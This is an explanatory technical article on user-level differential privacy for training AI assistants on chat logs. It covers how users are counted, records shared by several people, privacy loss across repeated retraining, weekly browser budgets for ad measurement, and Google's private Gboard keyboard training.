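| Situation | What counts as one user | Protection compared with what the person would think |
|---|---|---|
| One person has two accounts | Each account | Weaker: ε = 2 for the person |
| One person visits twenty times without signing in, and clears the cookies each time | Each visit | Much weaker: the group privacy formula gives no guarantee |
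| Four family members share an account | The family | Stronger for facts they all mention, but possibly weaker for one member's own chats |
| An employee has a work account and a personal one | Each account | Weaker: ε = 2 for facts in both |
| An employee's chats belong to a company workspace | The company | Stronger for anything typed at work |

One person can have several identifiers. Ars Technica's *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025) reports that OpenAI may slightly overcount its weekly users because some people use ChatGPT on several devices without logging in and others have accounts under different email addresses. A developer could exclude logged-out sessions from the training data. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI excluded logged-out users from its study of how people use ChatGPT.

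Hicke and Tomlinson had to identify WildChat users by their scrambled IP addresses, which they call far less reliable than the combination of logins and cookies that identifies Bing Copilot users. Research on web traffic sometimes uses a unit larger than a person. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), for example, groups ChatGPT use by household, whether or not anyone has logged in.

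Removing the shared family account removes all four people's chats, so ε = 1 covers a fact that they all mention, such as their address. With four separate accounts, the bound for that fact would be ε = 4. But the daughter may want to know what the model reveals about her own chats, given that her parents' chats stay in the log. Removing only her chats changes the account's contents, which counts as a replacement, so her ε could be as high as 2 if the developer calibrated the noise for removals.

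For the employee, if her company has agreed to training, the answer depends on how the developer groups business data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT Enterprise gives each organisation a centrally administered workspace with its own identifier, separate from employees' personal accounts. If the workspace is the unit, the guarantee covers everything that she and her colleagues typed there about her sick leave. But a cap of ten conversations would then apply to the whole company, even if it has 5,000 employees, so the developer has a strong reason to count each employee separately. If it does, her colleagues' remarks about her will belong to other units.

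A developer could try to merge the accounts that belong to one person, for example by matching phone numbers or devices. Merging too much seems safer than merging too little, because merging two strangers by mistake mostly just loses data, while missing a link weakens the guarantee. However, merging can also make the training data depend heavily on one person. Suppose Bob has signed in on the devices of 100 other people, so the software merges all their accounts into one group that can contribute at most ten conversations. If Bob had never used the assistant, those 100 people would be separate users and could contribute 1,000 conversations in total. Removing one person could therefore add about a thousand examples, as it could with duplicate removal.

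### Linking records in order to protect them

Merging accounts also requires the developer to know more about people, which conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. Even without merging, user-level DP needs records that someone can link to a user. The definition in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) assumes that every example carries a unique user identifier. *DPolicy* (2025), a system for tracking privacy loss across many releases, needs both a user ID and a timestamp on each record because its units combine a user with a period of time.

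The developer also has to keep track of who has reached the cap. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) links this tracking to its proofs that some private algorithms for data streams need a lot of memory. Intuitively, remembering which k users have reached the cap takes at least about k bits. An assistant's developer can easily store that much, since one bit for each of a billion accounts fits in 125 megabytes. But someone then has to store a list of the heaviest users, which is itself personal data.

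One reply is that the developer can confine the linking to preprocessing:

1. Replace each account number with a random code.
2. Group the conversations by code and keep at most G from each group, chosen at random.
3. Delete the codes and shuffle the remaining conversations.
4. Train on them with ELS, which needs to know G but not who wrote what.

The paper on ad prediction also caps each user's examples before applying an example-level algorithm. The people and machines that do the training never handle an identifier. Most assistants show users their past chats, so the company already stores linked records, and step 2 can run where those records are stored.

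The reply works less well for ULS, because each user's conversations must stay grouped until training ends. Together, those conversations can identify the person even if they are labelled only with a random code. A developer who takes data minimisation seriously may therefore prefer ELS, even where ULS would give a slightly better model.

### People who never signed up

Neither method groups records by the people they describe. For example, a woman with dementia may never have used an assistant, but her three children each ask one about her medication, care home and will. If ε = 1 for each user, the bound for facts that all three mention is ε = 3, with δ about 11 times larger. Nothing limits how many people write about her, because the cap applies only to how much each user contributes.

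If a man writes about his mother and no other user does, user-level DP protects her as well as it protects him. The same is true of someone whose email only one user pastes in to draft a reply. But if a manager sends a message to fifty people and each of them asks the assistant for a summary, her words appear in fifty users' data, and the group privacy formula gives her no meaningful guarantee.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) calls this interdependent privacy and mentions a case from WildChat in which a journalist shared WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The people in those messages had not agreed to share anything with WildChat.

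### When one record belongs to several people

Ganesh and colleagues' method for selecting examples without reading them is part of what they call the multi-attribution model. Each training example comes with a list of the people it belongs to, such as the sender and all recipients of an email. Mathematically, the people are the nodes of a hypergraph and the examples are its hyperedges, which can join any number of nodes instead of just two.

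The usual alternative is to assign each email to its sender. Suppose Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's data, removing Bob's data does not remove the email.

Ganesh and colleagues compare three guarantees:

| Guarantee | What may differ between adjacent datasets | What it hides about Bob's email |
|---|---|---|
| Example-level | The text of one email | One message |
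| Fixed-graph | The text of every email Bob sent or received | Everything those messages contain, but not who wrote to whom |
| Node privacy | Bob and all those emails are present or absent | Also that the emails exist |

They chose fixed-graph privacy because node privacy is very hard to achieve. Even to count the records privately, existing algorithms must solve an optimisation problem with one variable per record. Training would need something similar for every parameter at every step, which is impractical even for fairly small models.

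ULS doesn't work here either, because one email would affect the average gradients of several users. The developer instead selects emails so that nobody appears in more than k of them, then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to hide k examples, as in ELS.

This selection is trivial when each record has one owner. When records can have several owners, finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof uses the independent set problem, in which some points are joined by lines and the task is to find the largest set of points with no two joined.

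1. Turn each point into an example and each line into a user.
2. Let each user own the two examples at the ends of their line.
3. Set the cap to one, so the selection can never include both ends of a line.
4. The largest permitted selection is then the largest independent set, so a fast method for selecting examples would also solve the older problem.

Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead. It sorts the examples by how many people they belong to, starting with the fewest, and keeps each one if all of those people are still below the cap. For example, five emails might be between Alice and Bob, Bob and Dan, Carol and Bob, Dan and Carol, and Alice, Bob and Carol. With a cap of two emails per person, the algorithm keeps the first, second and fourth, and skips the third and fifth because Bob has already reached the cap. No selection could keep more than three, because Bob is in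 all but one of the emails.

They tested it on abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of 1.9 million scientific papers, where each abstract belongs to all of the paper's authors. For low caps, an exact solver could find the best possible selection:

| Cap per author | Kept by the greedy algorithm | Largest possible selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 |

The greedy algorithm kept almost 99 per cent of the maximum. It needed at most 1.25 per cent more noise, and the trained model's error was at most 0.25 per cent higher. The problem's theoretical difficulty therefore hardly mattered here, although the solver did not finish for caps above 3. The cap itself had a much larger effect, since a limit of two papers per author left only about a fifth of the archive.

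Keeping more examples does not always improve the model. When Ganesh and colleagues allowed repeats, the greedy algorithm reached 442,902 examples at a cap of 2, and this improved the model at every ε they tried, from 4 to 64. The exact solver reached 462,001 examples, but only 231,335 were different papers, and the model was worse. The solver often repeated single-author papers because each repeat uses up only one person's allowance.

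The greedy algorithm also favours papers with few authors. To measure the effect, the researchers trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The random selection broke the caps, so it was not private and served only as a comparison. It produced a noticeably better model. The difference was about as large as the loss in quality the greedy selection would suffer if ε fell from 8 to 5.7 or lower. Papers with more authors than the median were at least as useful for training as a random sample.

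The researchers then tried alternating between papers with few authors and papers with many. On arXiv, every such correction lost more by shrinking the dataset than it gained, so the uncorrected algorithm remained best. On an artificial task, a moderate correction helped. In the arXiv experiments, the researchers also calculated the noise for larger batches than they used, so reaching the stated ε would take more computation.

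Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, later improved the training step. They use correlated noise, in which each step cancels part of the noise from earlier steps. In the 2025 experiments on arXiv, this had done worse than DP-SGD, partly because nobody knew how to combine it with random sampling when records have several owners. In the new scheme, for a fixed number of steps after drawing an example, the software excludes every example that shares a person with it. In a test on papers with at least two authors and a cap of two, this did better than DP-SGD at ε = 2 and above, but not at ε = 1.

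### A chat log has no list of recipients

Ganesh and colleagues assume the list of people in each item is readily available, as it is in an email's header. For photographs, where software would first have to recognise the faces, they suggest making extra assumptions or assigning each picture to one user. A chat log is more like a photograph, because it records one account and everyone else appears in the text as "my mum", "the new manager" or a first name that thousands of people share.

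A developer could have a language model read every conversation and list the people in it. This would make the conflict with data minimisation much worse, because the lists would show who discusses whom, including people who never used the product. The model would also miss some people, and the cap would not apply to them.

Also, the proof that selection does not weaken privacy holds only if selection ignores the text. If software derives the lists from the text, changing what one person's conversations contain changes the lists, and so may change which of other people's conversations the algorithm keeps. The greedy rule would also favour conversations that mention nobody, such as questions about code or recipes, over requests for advice about a family.

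The method suits the parts of a log that have a list of owners, such as a conversation shared between several accounts. For everything else, the developer has to treat the account holder as the only owner.

### Does a secret have an owner?

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a perfect list of participants would not be enough, because private information in language has no fixed owner or boundary. In its main example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob later tells Charlie. If the developer removes all of Alice's messages, Bob's question about custody of the children remains. Even if the developer removes their whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie is still in the data.

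Fixed-graph privacy covers Alice's conversation with Bob because she took part in it, but not Bob's conversation with Charlie, even if they discuss her secret. Protecting the secret wherever it occurs would mean covering even a later remark that Alice is single. Brown and colleagues point out that differential privacy was attractive partly because nobody had to define what was sensitive.

They also object that the guarantee weakens for groups. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing. User-level DP would give almost no formal protection to a secret that so many people wrote about, even though it was just as sensitive when they all knew it.

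These objections are correct, but they apply less to an assistant's logs than to messages between people. Brown and colleagues accept that user-level DP is meaningful when a person's secrets appear only in that person's own text, such as a search history. Much of what people type to an assistant resembles a search history, because nobody else reads it or replies to it. The comparison fails when users paste in other people's messages, when relatives ask about the same patient, and when colleagues discuss the same project.

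Brown and colleagues also agree that training with DP is better for an individual than training the same model without it, and that actual leakage is often below the formal bound. They think a whole user's data is a much more appropriate unit than a word or a sentence. Their argument therefore gives developers a reason to claim less, but no reason to choose a smaller unit.

Audits could cover part of what the guarantee leaves out. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) notes that one person may post from several accounts and one account may refer to several people. Where reliable identifiers exist, it suggests enforcing a privacy budget for each user and testing separately whether related secrets, within one user's data or across several users', reveal more than intended. Such a test can find a leak about the woman with dementia but cannot rule one out.

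Brown and colleagues' preferred remedy is to train shared models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public, and to use private text only to personalise a model for its writer. That would rule out training a general assistant on chat logs. They doubt that consent can replace this rule, because everyone who knows a secret would have to agree to its use. The three children can each switch off training in their own settings, but their mother can't because she has no account.

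## What happens to the guarantee when models are retrained on new logs?

Users keep adding to an assistant's logs, and its developer keeps training new models on them. If the developer trains monthly and each run protects everything a user wrote that month, the privacy unit is one user's data for one month. The guarantee covers each month separately, but a user's job, family and illnesses usually stay the same from one month to the next, so the same facts can appear in many months' logs.

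### Twelve monthly models

Suppose the developer trains each month's model only on that month's chats, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each user. Under basic composition, which adds the parameters of each run, a user who wrote in all twelve months has a total ε of 24 against an attacker who can examine all twelve models. The factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 26 billion. A March conversation is used only in the March run, so its ε stays at 2.

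A tighter composition analysis gives a much lower total ε. If each run hides a user about as well as a single release with Gaussian noise, ε = 2 means that the user's data shifts the output by about 0.45 standard deviations. Combining twelve releases partly cancels the noise, so the shift grows by a factor of √12, to about 1.55 standard deviations. That corresponds to an ε of about 8.1, with δ still one in a million. An attacker who accepts 1 per cent false positives could then detect the user 22 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent from one model.

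| Data | Runs that use it | ε, basic composition | ε, tighter composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three months of one person's chats | 3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| One year | 12 | 24 | 8.1 |
| Ten years | 120 | 240 | 35 |

The total privacy loss still grows without limit. To keep the total for a whole year at ε = 2, the developer would need to add about 3.5 times as much noise in each run.

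The March conversation keeps its ε of 2 only if later runs leave it out. If the developer trains every new model on the entire archive, the conversation enters ten runs by December, and its total under basic composition is 20, not much better than its author's 24. Starting each run from the previous month's model doesn't add to the conversation's total, because that model is already differentially private and the guarantee survives post-processing.

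Calendar months can also split a single event across two units. Someone who receives a diagnosis on 28 January and asks about it until 5 February has chats in both months, so the basic bound for the episode is ε = 4.

### Protecting any stretch of time

Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*, proposed a guarantee without fixed boundaries, which they called w-event privacy. They treat a stream as a series of databases, one for each time step, in which each user has one row. Two streams are w-neighbouring if they meet two conditions:

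1. At every step where they differ, one database has a single row that the other lacks.
2. All the steps where they differ fit within w consecutive steps.

An algorithm satisfies w-event privacy if the usual DP inequality holds for all such pairs. With monthly steps and w = 3, the guarantee covers everything a person wrote in any three consecutive months, including the diagnosis that spanned two of them.

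This guarantee lies between event-level and user-level DP. In the paper's setting, where a user causes at most one event per step, the guarantee is event-level when w = 1 and becomes user-level as w approaches the length of the stream. Kellaris and colleagues point out that user-level privacy on an endless stream would require infinite noise, so they wanted a narrower guarantee.

Under the paper's main theorem, the ε values used in any w consecutive steps must add up to at most the total ε. With w = 12 months and a total ε of 2, the developer could use at most 2 in any 12 consecutive months, divided among them in several ways.

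- Spend 1/6 on a new model every month.
- Spend all 2 on one model and keep it for a year.
- Reserve half the budget for monthly checks of whether the data has changed enough to need a new release. Each release then takes half of what remains of the other half, so the first gets 0.5 and the second 0.25. Spending becomes available again once it is a year old.

Kellaris and colleagues designed the third scheme for published counts, and software can easily compare new counts with last month's. For a language model, the developer would have to measure privately how badly the old model handles new chats, which is harder.

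The theorem assumes that each release uses only the current step's data and earlier private releases, so it does not cover a developer who retrains on the archive. Its guarantee is also weaker for long-lasting facts than for short episodes. If the man with Parkinson's disease writes about it for three years, his chats fill three twelve-month windows, and the bound is ε = 6. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) extends the idea by letting different users set different privacy requirements.

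### How browsers budget by the week

Ad measurement faces the same problem because advertisers constantly want new figures. Delaney and colleagues note that designers commonly add a time period to the user, user × publisher and user × advertiser units, and that composition can cover several releases. They do not work out how a system should track the privacy loss that accumulates across those releases.

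Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2024) built *Cookie Monster*, a system that divides each device's history into epochs, such as weeks, and gives every advertiser a separate privacy budget for each epoch on each device. In a simplified version of their example, Ann sees a shop's ads in weeks 1 and 2, sees none in week 3, and buys shoes for 70 dollars in week 4. The shop has set a maximum of 100 dollars per purchase and requests a report with a certain ε.

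1. Her browser looks for the shop's ads in all four weeks.
2. The shop has already used up its budget for week 1, so the browser ignores that week's ad.
3. Week 2 has enough budget left. The browser deducts 0.7ε, because Ann's purchase is 70 per cent of the maximum, and credits that week's ad.
4. Weeks 3 and 4 contain no relevant ads, so they cost nothing.

This is individual DP, a variant in which each device's privacy loss depends on its own data. It uses much less of the privacy budget, since most people's browsing is irrelevant to most queries. But the remaining budget then depends on what Ann did, so the browser must hide it. When no usable ad remains, the browser sends an encrypted report that adds nothing to the count but looks like any other. The shop therefore undercounts its sales and doesn't know by how much. Tholoniat and colleagues let the shop use some extra budget to get a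 noisy count of the reports that might be affected.

Each week's privacy budget covers only the ads a person saw that week, so a site that uses it up gets no more budget for that data later. The W3C draft standard follows this design with epochs of one week, a length it calls "largely arbitrary". Longer epochs would let each site have a larger budget while keeping the overall rate of privacy loss low, but a site that used up its budget would wait longer for the next one.

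With separate budgets, as described earlier, one advertiser's results influence another's data. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that privacy loss can therefore exceed an advertiser's own budget by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of advertisers, even if nobody colludes. The sound alternative is one budget for everything that happens on a device in an epoch. An attacker could exhaust that budget by registering many websites, so *Big Bird* sets quotas for sites that show ads and sites that measure sales, and limits how many sites can use quotas after each user action. W3C adopted the scheme, and by August 2026 W3C's draft had reached wide review, a late stage before a candidate standard.

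The proof also applies outside advertising. If several teams at an AI company train on the same logs, one team's model can change what people type, and another team then trains on that text. The company should therefore keep one total of privacy loss across all its models.

### What a budget would do to a heavy user's chats

A chat developer could copy the browser rule exactly and give each month of a user's chats a budget of ε = 4. If every training run uses 2, March's chats can enter two runs, after which the developer must exclude them. This limits reuse of old chats, but each new month gets its own budget, so the user's total ε keeps growing.

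To limit the total for a year, the developer could give each user an annual budget of 8 and deduct from it only when a model is trained on that user's chats. Someone who writes every month would use up the budget by the end of April, and new models from May to December would exclude their chats. Someone who used the assistant in only four months would never be excluded. Models trained later in the year would therefore include fewer chats from regular users, and would miss the questions those users ask in the run-up to Christmas.

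The developer could avoid this by using each user's chats in only every third monthly model, starting from a month chosen at random. Regular users' chats would still be used in four models a year, but each model would include about a third of those users. Both rules depend only on each user's own history, so removing one person does not change which other users' chats are included. As with Ann's browser, the developer would have to add noise to safely publish how many people had run out of budget.

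### How often a phone may train Google's keyboard

Google's Gboard keyboard is the main deployed example of user-level DP in models that a company retrains. Its small language models suggest the next word and correct typing mistakes. The original system used federated learning, and the server added noise to the sum of the phones' clipped updates. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that the privacy unit is a device, which is the same as a user for people who have one phone and don't share it.

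The server cannot sample phones at random, because a phone takes part only when it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds correlated noise and does not need random sampling for its guarantee. The guarantee depends on the amount of noise, the maximum number of rounds any phone takes part in, and the minimum number of rounds before the same phone can take part again. A timer on each phone enforces this gap. In 2023, Google set the timers to between 48 and 144 hours, depending on the model.

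The number of phones limits how long the gap can be. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the same phone must return within about 153 rounds on average. Smaller language communities therefore tend to get weaker guarantees, as the published values show (all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰):

| Model | ε | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 13.69 | About 830,000 phones, each in up to 8 rounds |
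| Spanish, Spain, first version | 8.9 | 24-hour timer |
| Spanish, Spain, second version | 5.37 | Timer of 144 hours |
| Spanish, Spain, third version | 3.42 | Better noise method, same number of phones per round |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.994 | Over 12,000 phones per round, each in at most 2 of 2,000 rounds |

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported more than 30 such models and called this the largest known deployment of user-level DP. The Brazilian model took 14 days to train, and Xu and Zhang believed it was among the first models trained directly on user data to have an announced ε below 1.

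Xu and colleagues specify that their guarantee covers "a single training run" and excludes tuning the settings or choosing the final version. A phone that took part in all three Spanish runs has a total ε of 17.7 by basic composition, or about 11 by tighter composition. The newest model's ε of 3.42 is correct for that model but does not cover what all three models together may reveal about the phone's owner.

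Google has since improved the noise method again. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) introduced BLT-DP-FTRL, which uses little memory and still works well if the developer misjudges the number of rounds or the gap between a phone's appearances, both of which are hard to predict. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that Google had adopted it and replaced every older Gboard model trained on user data without DP.

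### Uploading the data once

In 2026, Google moved some of this training from phones to its servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted typing data. Only specific, publicly logged programs can decrypt the data, and they run inside secure hardware that hides it from Google's own operators. Outsiders can inspect the programs and check how they add noise.

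Because the server has all the uploads before training starts, it can space out each phone's appearances evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of rounds any phone appeared in from 8 to 3 and raised the smallest gap between a phone's appearances from 561 rounds to 1,822. The same guarantee then required a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

Google tested the new English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. People typed as fast as with the production model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget a third as large, measured by ρ, an alternative to ε that adds up across runs. Measured by ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the difference is smaller, about 4.1 compared with 7.5.

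The system limits repeated use of data in two ways. Its decryption keys expire, for example after 30 days, so later runs cannot decrypt old uploads. And if a run crashes, the system lets it resume only from a point after its last published result. Otherwise the program could publish the same round twice with different noise, and anyone who averaged the two results could learn more than the guarantee allows.

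### What differs in a data centre

An assistant's developer already holds the logs, so it can sample users at random, as ULS requires, or schedule when their chats are used. McMahan and colleagues note that their algorithm also works in a data centre. The developer can keep a single record of all the training runs that used a person's chats, whereas Google's phones only enforce a waiting time.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* calls user-level privacy a natural fit for federated learning because each phone already holds its owner's data separately. Central chat logs have to be grouped by account first. They also tend to remain available for later training runs. Gboard uses expiring keys to limit reuse, but a developer training on central logs has to impose that limit itself.

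Daly and colleagues have trained models with up to 10 million parameters in the new system, but assistants have billions, so Gboard's results do not show that a large assistant would remain useful under a similar guarantee. Google uses the keyboard data indirectly for its own large models. Xu and Zhang describe using small private models to help decide which artificial examples most resemble real typing, then fine-tuning a large proofreading model on a dataset that gives those examples more weight.

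Training on a synthetic dataset suits a developer who retrains often. Once the dataset has a DP guarantee, the developer can train any number of models on it without further privacy loss, because post-processing preserves DP. Further loss occurs only when the developer uses new chats to update the dataset. Deleting an account keeps a person's chats out of that update, but it cannot reverse the privacy loss from models and datasets the developer has already released.
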